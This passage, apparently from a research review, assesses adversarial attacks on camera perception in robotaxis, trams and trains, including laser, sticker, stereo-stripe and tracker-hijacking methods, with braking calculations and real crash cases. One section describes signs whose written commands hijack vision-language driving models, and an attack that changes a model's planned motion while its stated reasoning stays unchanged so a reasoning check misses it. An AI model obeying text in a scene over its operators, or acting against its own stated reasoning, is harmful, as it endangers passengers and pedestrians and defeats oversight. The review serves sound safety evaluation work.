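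Daylight limits the attack most, because the lamp has to outshine it. In simulations on German signs, the attack that lowered the speed limit worked on 96% of images in near-darkness and 92% at 2,000 lux, a measure of the light falling on the sign. It worked on 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Direct sunlight typically exceeds 30,000 lux. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, so their high success rates apply to dusk, night and deep shade. Vehicle headlights made no significant difference.

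The attack also assumes that the vehicle relies on vision alone. Zimmer and colleagues argue that a map would not make the attack harmless, because a car that reads 20 km/h on a sign where its map has 80 will probably brake. Their argument works for a false low limit but is less convincing for a false high one, since a cautious vehicle could keep to the lower of the two values.

A laser can change the colour a traffic light appears to be on camera. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a rapidly flashing laser can colour some rows and leave others unchanged. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a 2022 attack by Yan, Xu and others that used this effect to make red lights look green and green lights look red. It worked better at turning green into red, which is the safer error because it makes the vehicle stop. The attacker has to keep the beam on a moving car's camera lens and match the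 camera's timing.

*Fool the Stoplight* also describes a later attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues. The attacker aims the laser at the traffic light instead, from up to 25 metres away, and so doesn't need to follow the car. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases, but the trials took place indoors and at low speed.

### Disturbing the camera itself

Zimmer and colleagues also list attacks that use ultrasound or electromagnetic interference. Some cameras have a motion sensor that measures shaking so that the camera can correct for it. The right kind of sound makes the sensor register a movement that did not happen, and the correction then blurs the image. Electromagnetic interference acts on the electronics and can corrupt the image signal. Either attack could make a detector miss a person on the road or misclassify an object.

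Neither method leaves a trace on the street, but the attacker has to be within range when the vehicle passes. A disturbance that ruins the whole image is also easier for the vehicle to detect than a false sign, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state.

A triggered patch makes the disturbance more precise. Two examples are TPatch, which responds to sound, and L-HAWK, which responds to a laser. If T stands for the disturbance, the attacker looks for a pattern p such that

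the network answers correctly on the scene with p, and wrongly on T(the scene with p).

The patch has no effect without the disturbance. A bus operator could drive past the patch every day for a month and record no errors, and the attacker could then use the disturbance on one particular bus. A test drive that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that a route is free of such patches. However, the attacker has to get both the patch and the disturbance right at the same moment, on a moving vehicle.

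Scratching a camera's lens can have a lasting effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratches that spread incoming light into streaks, which shift the distances a neural network estimates from the image. The effect appeared in simulation and with real cameras, both in a network that estimates depth from a single image and in one that locates objects in three dimensions. Adding a second camera with a clean lens did not prevent it. The attacker must touch the vehicle once, which is easier with a robotaxi waiting at the kerb than with a train in a closed depot.

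### Stripes that falsify distance

Many vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side, as people do with two eyes. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. If B is the gap between the cameras, f their focal length measured in pixels and d the shift between the images, also in pixels, then

distance = f × B / d.

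If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts by 20 pixels between their images is 15 metres away. The software finds this shift by searching the right image for a small piece of the left one.

Stripes make this search ambiguous because each one looks like its neighbours. If they repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels fit about equally well, giving distances of 20, 15 and 12 metres. Driving closer does not resolve the ambiguity. At half the distance, the true shift and the stripe spacing both double, so each candidate distance halves, to 10, 7.5 and 6 metres. A tracker that checks whether the distance shrinks smoothly would therefore accept a false value, provided the software kept making the same mistake.

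In September 2026, researchers led by Sara Rampazzi reported that they had projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The announcement gives no success rates or distances. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

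If an object seems closer than it is, a vehicle may brake for it, which mainly endangers whoever is following. If the object seems too far away or blends into the background, the vehicle may hit it. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a vehicle camouflage designed to cause this second kind of error. In a distance map calculated from two cameras, a camouflaged vehicle blended into what lay behind it, as did a figure of a person with a similar pattern in simulation. In the paper's tests on Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, Apollo detected an uncamouflaged vehicle ahead, slowed down and changed lanes, which is the reaction the attack tries to suppress.

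A carefully designed poster can fool the software when an ordinary striped one of the same size may be harmless. *DepthVanish* (Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch did almost nothing, as the software measured 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The researchers had to redesign the patch before it worked, and the new version also fooled commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras. The Florida researchers likewise found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

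People can see such patterns but have little reason to suspect them. The attack works only on vehicles that measure distance with paired cameras, and a vehicle that also uses lidar has a second measurement to compare with the cameras' result.

### Signs that give orders

Some research vehicles now use a large vision-language model to choose actions, much as *RailVQA* uses one to recommend actions for a train. These models can read text in the scene and can wrongly treat it as instructions.

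The reason lies in how they process their input. Burbano and colleagues write the model's output as

y = L(V(image), T(instructions)).

One component turns the camera image into lists of numbers, another does the same with the operator's written instructions, and a language model produces an answer from both. The language model receives the words on a roadside sign in the same form as the operator's instructions, and nothing in this design guarantees that it will give the operator priority.

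Text on an object can make a vision model misidentify it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues with CLIP, a network that matches images with words. When they stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on it. The same study cites a later test of 99 models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

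CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", uses written commands on signs to change a vehicle's decisions. Burbano and colleagues search for an effective sign in two stages. First, a language model proposes short commands, receives feedback on which ones changed the vehicle's decision, and proposes more until it has a list of promising phrases. Then an optimisation program tries combinations of phrase and colour on a set of images and concentrates on those that work most often. The attack is black-box because the attacker only needs to know the target model's instructions and see its answers.

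The researchers tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then asks it for an action. They inserted the signs into photographs from a public driving collection. In a typical scene, the car stands at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and the correct action is to brake. The signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of attempts with OpenAI's GPT-4o and in about 55% with InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download.

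The signs worked nearly as well on photographs not used in the search. The researchers also printed signs for a small robot car. They placed a second robot in its path, so that the right command was to stop. They then put a sign, either on the second robot or beside it, that told the car to keep going. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the attacker's action.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
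|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new photographs even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign and far more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, better text recognition does not necessarily make a model safer, because it also helps the model read the attacker's sign.

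One of GPT-4o's written explanations described the robot in the way and noted the risk of a collision, but recommended driving on because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model had recognised the obstacle, so a better obstacle detector would not have helped.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their colours. In tests aimed at making DriveLM proceed, the complete method succeeded in 84% of cases with GPT-4o. The success rate was 66% with well-chosen words but plain colours, and 58% with optimised colours but a phrase picked at random from the list. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders cannot always read the command.

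Burbano and colleagues did not test a production vehicle. DriveLM is a research system, and both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving. The robot-car percentages come from photographs taken from the robot's position in varied light, so they measure wrong commands rather than collisions. The only test with a continuously moving vehicle used a simulated drone, which a sign diverted to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. These results are a strong reason not to let such a model control a vehicle on its own, but they cannot show how often a robotaxi now in service would obey a sign.

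A driverless vehicle can't ignore all text, since it has to obey a closure notice or a road worker holding up a board. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) uses edited street scenes and six camera views to show an unprotected model failing to tell which text applied to it. Told to drive ahead, the model turned right because of an advertisement with the words "turn right". Told to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign, it drove on. These are single examples, and the paper did not test them on the road.

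Some evidence suggests that models built for driving are less likely to follow malicious instructions. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested Alpamayo, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Plainly worded malicious instructions changed the reasoning only a little and did not make the planned path noticeably worse. But the instructions were entered through the model's text input, so the result may not apply to signs seen through the camera.

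Text can also do harm without giving an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text placed in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for longer than it needs to. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 metres in each extra second.

*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) examines an attack on Alpamayo, a driving model that explains its decisions in writing. The attack changes the model's input images, aiming to alter the planned movement while leaving the written reasoning unchanged. A second program that checked the reasoning for signs of an attack could then miss it. The attack is white-box and changes image data inside the computer, without using a printed object. If someone achieved the same effect in the street, the vehicle could give a sensible reason for stopping and drive on anyway.

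## What has been shown on trains and trams?

Researchers have fooled neural networks by digitally altering pictures from trams and trains. The tram experiments are the most detailed, but they used no printed patterns or moving vehicles. Judging whether the street attacks on cars would also work on a railway therefore depends largely on how the two settings differ.

### Obstacles that vanish on a tram line

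In *Adversarial Example Generation Method for Vehicle Environment Perception System*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used 1,094 images recorded on the Longhua tram line in Shenzhen, China. They ran a white-box attack on YOLOv3, an older relative of the detector in *RailVQA*.

To hide objects, their program adds up the scores of everything the detector finds in an image, then alters the image in many small gradient steps to lower that sum. In the published example, the detector found the objects in the original image but missed them in the altered one, where no pixel had changed by more than 5% of the brightness range. Across the whole set, the attack lowered mean average precision further than either of two older methods, though the paper plots these results without giving the numbers. But under the per-pixel limit, its altered images looked less like the originals than those made by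 the older methods.

A second attack made the detector label cars as buses in 115 tram images that contained both. This mistake matters less for safety, because a tram has to stop for either. An alteration attack that made the detector label a person as a catenary pole (which carries the overhead wire) would be more dangerous, but Huang and colleagues did not try one.

To repeat this on a working tram, an attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the network. Someone with that much access could simply play back a recording of an empty track. The experiment is better evidence that the detector has a weakness than that someone at the roadside could exploit it.

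*Two Improved Methods of Generating Adversarial Examples against Faster R-CNNs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, attacked a different detector for trams. This attack was also white-box and carried out on image files. The program needed up to 220 seconds per image. A tram at 30 km/h covers about 1.8 km in that time, so this version was too slow for a live camera, although faster computers and simpler attacks would reduce the time. The group has also made a physical attack, but it targeted a Chinese stop sign for road traffic.

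### Bad weather and an attack together

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*, studied attacks that coincide with bad weather. They used software to add effects such as rain, snow and fog to images, and combined these with one of two black-box attacks, StrRS or DAG-NES. The table gives the average fall in each measure, including recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds.

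| Measure | Weather and StrRS | Weather and DAG-NES |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 39% |
| Recall | 90% | 62% |
| Mean average precision, boxes need only overlap roughly | 87% | 54% |
| Mean average precision, averaged over stricter overlaps | 89% | 63% |

These figures do not separate the effect of the attack from that of the weather. But if both trials used the same simulated weather, weather alone can explain a fall of at most 54% in the third row, so StrRS must account for at least the other 33 points.

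It is also unclear how much the result has to do with driving, because "track detection" can mean finding the path ahead of the train or finding damage to the rails. A companion paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection via Frequency Domain Denoising* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), refers to "actual track defect data", which suggests that the detectors inspect rails. If so, an attack could cause them to miss a crack, which is serious, but it would not make a driverless train overlook a person.

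Hou, An and colleagues (2019), in *High-speed rail operating environment recognition based on neural network and adversarial training*, built a set of images and trained networks to recognise the surroundings of high-speed lines. The networks were accurate on ordinary images but easy to fool with repeated small gradient steps. Training on attacked images made them more resistant without reducing that accuracy. Recognising a type of scene is easier than finding a person on the rails, so these results are weak evidence about obstacle detection. *Research on adversarial attacks and defense performance of image classification models* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses attacks on image classifiers and appeared in a Chinese journal for locomotive engineers, a sign that the railway industry is also interested in the subject.

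### How well do railway detectors work without an attacker?

RAIL-BENCH, a public test by Bätz and colleagues, measures how well detectors work without an attack, which matters because an attack can only hide what a detector would otherwise have found. Its object test has 1,500 images for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for scoring, drawn from stations, cities, open country and staged scenes. The detector has to find trains, signals, signal poles, catenary poles, road vehicles, bicycles and people.

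Bätz and colleagues tested YOLOv11L, a general-purpose detector, before and after retraining it on their railway images. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score in the first three rows is an average over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a predicted box must fit the object. For the other rows, a looser fit is enough.

| What the detector had to find | Before retraining | After retraining |
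|---|---|---|
| All classes, easy objects | 20.4 | 35.1 |
| All classes, moderate level | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| All classes, hard level | 9.8 | 16.7 |
| People | 45.4 | 58.7 |
| Trains | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| Road vehicles | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Signals | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Bicycles | 6.9 | 4.4 |

Average precision combines missed objects and false alarms over all possible confidence thresholds, so a score of 58.7 for people does not mean that the detector misses 41% of them. But the scores are low for a task on which lives would depend, and the score for signals is especially poor. The test measures only how well the detector locates signals, not whether it can tell what a signal shows or which track it applies to.

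The easy level covers objects that fill at least 2,500 pixels (50 by 50) and are mostly unobstructed. A train travelling at 80 km/h needs roughly 175 metres to stop. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide appears about 10 pixels tall and 3 wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A lens five times as long makes that 49 by 14, or about 700 pixels, which is still far below the minimum. The score for easy objects therefore gives little indication of whether a train at that speed would detect people in time.

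These are baseline results from standard models with largely standard settings. The models used single images, without lidar or a tracker, and a manufacturer with years of its own recordings should do better. Some published scores are much higher. *Railway obstacle intrusion detection and risk assessment based on MSIA-YOLOv8 and DALNet* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 97.3% for its own detector on a railway dataset, at 137 images a second. That score can't be compared with the baseline results because the test images differ, and scores depend heavily on how small and how hidden the objects are. To interpret such a score, an operator would need to know how far away the people in the test images were.

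Weak detectors also make attacks harder to measure. If a detector already misses half of the distant signals, an experiment has to count only the extra misses that the attack causes, as the comparison with a plain white patch did for cars.

### Distance weakens a small pattern

Printed patches are harder to use against trains because a train's camera has a long view ahead. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a road test in which a car with a camera drove up to a person who had a patterned sheet of A4 paper on their chest. When the sheet was blank, the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, detected the person with over 90% confidence. With the pattern, it missed the person throughout the last four metres, which took the car more than two seconds to cover, so it was moving at less than about 7 km/h.

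With the 1,000-pixel focal length used above, the sheet is about 74 pixels tall at four metres and less than 2 pixels tall at 175 metres, which is too small to show any pattern. The print would have to be about 9 metres wide and 13 metres high to look as large from 175 metres as the A4 sheet does from four. A longer lens reduces the size needed, but even at five times the focal length the print would be larger than the person it was meant to hide.

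However, the same distance means that a person fills very few pixels in the image. Someone ten pixels tall may score only just above the detection threshold, so a small disturbance could be enough to make the detector miss them. An attacker might use a large surface near the track, such as a banner on a bridge, or interfere with the camera itself. Nobody in the studies described here has tried either method against a train.

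### A fixed route helps both sides

A train's camera passes each point on the line at the same height and, to within centimetres, in the same sideways position. An attacker designing a pattern to fool the camera can therefore ignore most of the sideways positions that would matter on a road and concentrate on distance and light. The camera of every train on that track would then view the pattern from the angle it was made for.

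But the operator knows the route just as well. It can record what the line normally looks like, store the position of every signal and send staff to check any new board. A robotaxi company can do some of this too, but a city street changes far more from day to day. Fences also keep people off many main-line tracks, though not off the bridges and private land in the camera's view. Tram tracks in the street are as easy to reach as a bus route.

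Where tracks run in parallel, an attacker may get the software to read the neighbouring track's signal, an opportunity with no close equivalent in an ordinary traffic lane. The early General Electric system made this mistake without any attack. RAIL-BENCH suggests that tracing the tracks is still difficult. The best score for locating short pieces of rail was 53.5 out of 100, and the best score for grouping them into the correct complete rails was 32.4. Bätz and colleagues stress that correct grouping matters for identifying the train's own track. A map of which signal belongs to which track would remove much of the attacker's opportunity.

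### Few images for builders, and the same few for attackers

Few railway images are public, and each public set of signal images covers only one country. FRSign contains 105,352 images of French signals, but Bätz and colleagues note that many are near-duplicates from the same recordings. GERALD contains 5,000 images of German signals. A company that trains a signal reader on one of these sets has little variety to work with, and attackers can train a substitute network on the same images.

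An operator can deny attackers this shortcut by training on its own recordings and keeping them private. Attacks developed on another network may still work on the operator's, but their success is less certain. Keeping the recordings private also makes the system harder for outside researchers to test, which may partly explain why so few have studied attacks on trains.

### How far do the road results carry over?

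An attacker who knows how a detector works and can change the pixels in its images can fool it on railway scenes as well as street scenes. Huang and colleagues ran their hiding and alteration attacks on the tram images and on 404 images from German streets, and the attacks worked on both.

Of the rail vehicles, street trams are the most comparable to road vehicles for physical attacks, because they often run at similar speeds to buses and may use similar detectors. A patch that hides a pedestrian from a car at ten metres would probably also hide one from a tram at that distance if their detectors are alike. This is an inference, and an experiment with a printed patch on a test track could settle it cheaply.

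Much more is conjecture on main lines. The nearest comparison to an attack on a railway signal is a test by Pavlitska and colleagues, who used a printed patch to attack a road traffic light. Their car drove on at first and recognised the red light only in the last few metres. A train that recognised a signal that late would pass it at almost full speed. But a train must recognise the signal from hundreds of metres away, where a patch of the same size would be a few pixels across, and nobody knows whether a larger one would work. The infrared attack changed the appearance of signs that reflect light, so it might work on a trackside speed board at dusk, but a railway light signal produces its own light and might be harder to alter.

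Stripes that make paired cameras misjudge distance are less of a threat to a main-line train, because such cameras measure long distances poorly anyway. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 200 metres away shifts by only 1.5 pixels between the two images. A train would need cameras much farther apart, longer lenses, or another way to measure distance.

Written commands are a possible threat only where a language model helps to decide how the train moves. Zhang and colleagues propose such a model for trains, but they argue that question-and-answer tests made for road driving do not transfer directly, because a train is bound to its track and must follow strict signalling rules. Those rules could help a defender, because software on a train could ignore any text that isn't on a recognised railway sign, whereas a bus could plausibly meet a roadside sign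 telling it to turn or wait.

Cameras that watch doors and platform edges may work in conditions more like those of the road experiments than cab cameras do. People stand a few metres away and fill much of the image, so a pattern on clothing would be large enough for the camera to pick up. With a fixed platform camera, an attacker also has to prepare for only one viewpoint. But the person wearing the pattern would usually be the one in danger, so an attacker would have less reason to use it unless it was on something another passenger carried.

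## When does a wrong recognition become a crash?

A detector's mistake leads to a crash only if several other conditions hold. The mistake has to last long enough to get past the tracker, and it has to change the vehicle's plan. Many mistakes do not change the plan. For example, a tram that mistakes a bus for a car still brakes. The vehicle's other safeguards also have to miss the mistake, and the vehicle must be too close to stop by the time it recognises what is really there. Most researchers who attacked signs and obstacles measured only the detector's mistakes, so their success rates do not measure how often a vehicle would crash.

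### Getting past the tracker

Trackers react to a change only after a delay. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *ControlLoc* that a typical tracker starts following an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive images, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several more. They conclude that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive images to affect the driving.

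That allows one failure in 60. If a patch hides a car in 90% of images, and each image is independent of the others, the chance of at most one failure in 60 images is 1.4%. In practice, failures tend to cluster because glare or a bad angle lasts for several images, so the true figure could be quite different.

An attack is far more likely to succeed if the detector has not yet found the object. If the tracker needs three detections in a row before it starts following something, the same patch, which hides the object in 90% of images, prevents any such run in 60 images about 95% of the time. Printed patches rarely benefit from this because they are too small to work from far away, so the tracker is usually following the object before the patch takes effect.

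Ma and colleagues found a way around the delay. Their patch, printed and fixed to the back of a car, makes the detector draw the car's box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the car it is already following and calculates that the car is moving sideways. After a few such images, the tracked position has drifted so far that the correct box no longer matches it. The tracker then continues the false track for a while and treats the real car as a new object that it must first confirm.

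On recorded driving videos, the attack took an average of 2.8 images and worked in 98.1% of cases. With printed patches on a real car, filmed in and on top of a parking structure, it worked in 77.5% of 40 videos. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker. Tracking therefore protects well against scattered errors but much less well against an attack designed to exploit the tracker.

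### How late is too late?

An attack does not have to hide an obstacle until the moment of impact. It only has to hide it until the vehicle can no longer stop. If the vehicle travels at speed v, recognises the obstacle at distance D, starts braking after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, it hits the obstacle at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − vt)),

or stops in time if the number under the root is zero or less.

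A street tram travelling at 50 km/h needs about 45 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 2.5 m/s². It covers 7 metres before braking and 38.5 while braking. That braking rate is realistic for an emergency stop in a modern tram, which has magnetic brakes that grip the rail, and is about twice the rate of an ordinary stop. A robotaxi with the same speed and delay needs 21 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road. The table shows what happens if each vehicle recognises a stationary obstacle late.

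| Distance at recognition | Tram hits the obstacle at | Robotaxi hits the obstacle at |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 40 m | 19 km/h | stops in time |
| 30 m | 32 km/h | stops in time |
| 20 m | 41 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 48 km/h | 44 km/h |

A vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of the braking distance, so a small delay in recognition greatly increases the impact speed. A tram that recognises a person at 40 metres, about five metres too late to stop, still hits them at 19 km/h.

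The same calculation shows how long an attack must last. If a tram's camera would normally recognise a person at 60 metres, the attacker has to hide them for the next 14 or 15 metres, which the tram covers in about a second, or ten images at ten images a second. For the robotaxi, the attacker has to hide them for 39 metres, or 28 images. If the tracker waits for five detections before it reports a new object, the tram travels another 7 metres after the attack has ended before the person is reported.

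Main-line trains brake even more gently, usually at between 0.7 and 1.2 m/s². At 0.9 m/s², with the same half-second delay, a train needs about 1.1 km to stop from 160 km/h and 285 metres from 80 km/h. The rule of thumb of five times a car's braking distance gave only 175 metres for 80 km/h because it implies 1.4 m/s², which is strong braking for a main-line train. Human drivers notice a person at a median distance of 240 metres in daytime. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.9 m/s² would hit a person noticed at that distance at about 33 km/h, even with no attack.

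This makes attacks on obstacle detection less important for fast trains. If the camera on the 160 km/h train recognises a person at 300 metres, the train still hits them at 138 km/h. Hiding the person completely would therefore raise the impact speed by 22 km/h, which would almost certainly not change the outcome. Such an attack could do the most damage at moderate speeds, where the camera would otherwise have recognised the person in time. A false proceed signal is still dangerous at high speed, because a train that wrongly passes a signal may need a kilometre to stop.

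### Letting the simulated vehicle drive

Closed-loop tests measure what follows from an error, and researchers run nearly all of them in simulators because of the danger. Ma and colleagues used Baidu's Apollo software in 160 simulated runs at 20 and 40 km/h. In half of the runs, the false track placed a real obstacle outside the lane, so that the vehicle drove into it. In the other half, it placed a parked car in the lane, so that the vehicle made an unnecessary emergency stop.

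| Speed | Collision with the obstacle | Needless emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 65% | 97.5% |
| 40 km/h | 77.5% | 85% |

Without the attack, Apollo neither crashed nor braked needlessly. The researchers fed Apollo false track positions modelled on their outdoor videos, rather than showing the patch to the simulated camera. The runs therefore tested how the planner responds to tracking errors, on the assumption that the patch would cause the same errors on a moving vehicle.

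*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both programs turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. One attack blurred the camera images, as sound aimed at a camera's motion sensor can, while the other sensors kept working normally. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

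| Images blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in eleven | 36 | 70 |
| One in four | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Transfuser finished the route with a penalty of 0.36 when one image in eleven was blurry. It must have had two collisions with vehicles, because the only way to get 0.36 is 0.6 × 0.6. When one image in four was blurry, the penalty was 0.18, which means two collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. At 20 images a second, one in eleven is fewer than two blurry images a second, and a tracker of the kind described above would filter them out. Transfuser has no separate tracker, which may explain why such brief errors were enough to cause collisions.

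A low score does not always mean a crash. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.26 with no offences. It had covered only about three metres of the 1,130-metre route.

Sahu and colleagues used a single route, and chance clearly affected the results. Interfuser scored 100 in some of the attacked runs, better than its 74.2 without an attack. Without an attack, its safety controller, which overrides risky commands, made it so cautious that it ran out of time. The fall from 100 to 0.13 is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of 20 or 30 points between two attacks could be.

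An attacker with access to a vehicle's computers can aim it at a particular target. In *Adversarial Object-Aware Steering Attacks for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Jeon, Yook and colleagues altered each camera image before it reached the network steering a simulated car. The car hit the chosen stationary object in 90% of 40 attempts, compared with 10% without interference and 17.5% with random noise. The car never exceeded 15 km/h, and the attack affected only the steering. From that speed, a separate emergency brake could stop the car in little more than a metre once applied, but the paper describes no such brake.

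Steering can also go wrong for minutes at a time without a crash. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, watches how the victim responds, and keeps changing the pattern on the screen to draw the victim off its route. In the CARLA simulator, this brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes for each of two driving programs. The attack worked in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction and in 20 of 26 on routes with three. It failed in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern.

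Only about three-quarters of the individual pattern changes turned the steering the intended way, but the attacker could try again after each failure. A per-image success rate can therefore understate how well an attack works if it adapts to the vehicle, though it overstates the success of one that has to work without a break. The diverted cars braked hard less than half as often as on the same routes without an attack and ran no red lights, though they failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. A safeguard that looks for dangerous movements would therefore detect little. The risk is mainly to robotaxi passengers, because a bus operator can quickly notice that a bus has left its fixed route, and a tram's rails determine where it goes.

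### Braking for something that is not there

Stopping is usually the safer mistake, but it can still hurt people. When a tram brakes at 2.5 m/s², a standing passenger feels as if the floor had suddenly tilted forward by 14 degrees. In a bus braking at 7 m/s², which is hard for a road vehicle, the tilt is 35 degrees. A passenger with no grip at all can hit a partition two metres ahead at up to 11 km/h in the tram and 19 km/h in the bus. Robotaxi passengers sit and wear seat belts, so braking is much less dangerous for them.

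Someone travelling behind the vehicle may be in more danger than its passengers. Suppose a robotaxi at 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a projected figure, and a car is following 14 metres behind, a one-second gap. If the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car hits the stationary robotaxi at about 35 km/h. With a gap of 21 metres, the car would stop just in time.

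A working signalling system keeps trains far enough apart to avoid rear-end collisions, so false braking on a railway mostly causes delay. On a metro with a train every two minutes, a ten-minute halt holds up the next five trains. If the halt lasts much longer, passengers may try to climb out onto the track.

A vehicle that has stopped correctly can also be in the wrong place. In Las Vegas in November 2017, a driverless shuttle stopped for a lorry that was reversing into an alley, and the lorry kept coming until it hit the shuttle. There were seven passengers and an attendant on board, according to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, which classes the collision as minor. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.)

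Japanese trials have had a similar mix of small accidents. In *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a collection of cases for local organisers, Japan's transport ministry counts one incident related to the automation in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the rise to the growing number of trials. The count includes only incidents the ministry knew about. In one type of case, a passenger fell when the vehicle suddenly accelerated. In another, the system misjudged the area it had to check for possible collisions, and the vehicle touched another vehicle.

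Operators have a strong reason to suppress false alarms. They usually do this by requiring a higher confidence score, more consecutive detections or a short wait before braking. Each of these also delays braking for a real person.

### Crashes with no attacker

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how much that wait can matter. An Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct a timeline of the last seconds. The labels in that timeline came from radar and lidar rather than the cameras, but the software treated a wrong label the same way whichever sensor it came from.

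Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Every time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not detect that she was crossing, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 29 metres, but the software never began braking for her.

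The software predicted that she would be directly in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 22 metres away and needed 27 metres to stop, even with instant full braking. The software did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 63 km/h. The design did not allow full braking just to soften a collision that the software could no longer avoid.

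Neither of the remaining safeguards prevented the crash. The car came with Volvo's own automatic braking, but Uber switched it off during tests. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The radar and lidar detected the woman with at most brief gaps, so no one would have counted this as a successful hiding attack. But an attacker who could make a label flicker between "vehicle" and "bicycle" might have produced the same result in that software. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes, and to brake fully even when braking can only soften the impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the collision. That is Uber's own estimate, but it agrees with the distances in the NTSB's data, which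 left the car plenty of room to stop at that point.

A camera error caused a collision in Eiheiji, a town in central Japan, on 29 October 2023. A small driverless cart carrying four passengers failed to recognise a parked bicycle and hit its pedal at about 4 km/h. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and none of the passengers was hurt, according to the town's report as summarised by The Japan Times (2023). It was the first accident in Japan with a vehicle approved for Level 4. The town suspended the service. Arab News reports that it resumed in March 2024 after work on the cart's visual recognition.

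Here the recognition failed completely, and nothing else stopped the cart before it reached the bicycle. The low speed prevented any harm. The transport ministry's approval notice of March 2023 describes the cart as a converted electric golf-style vehicle that followed a cable in the road at 12 km/h. A driverless bus that made the same mistake at 40 km/h would have a hundred times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the cart had at 4 km/h, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

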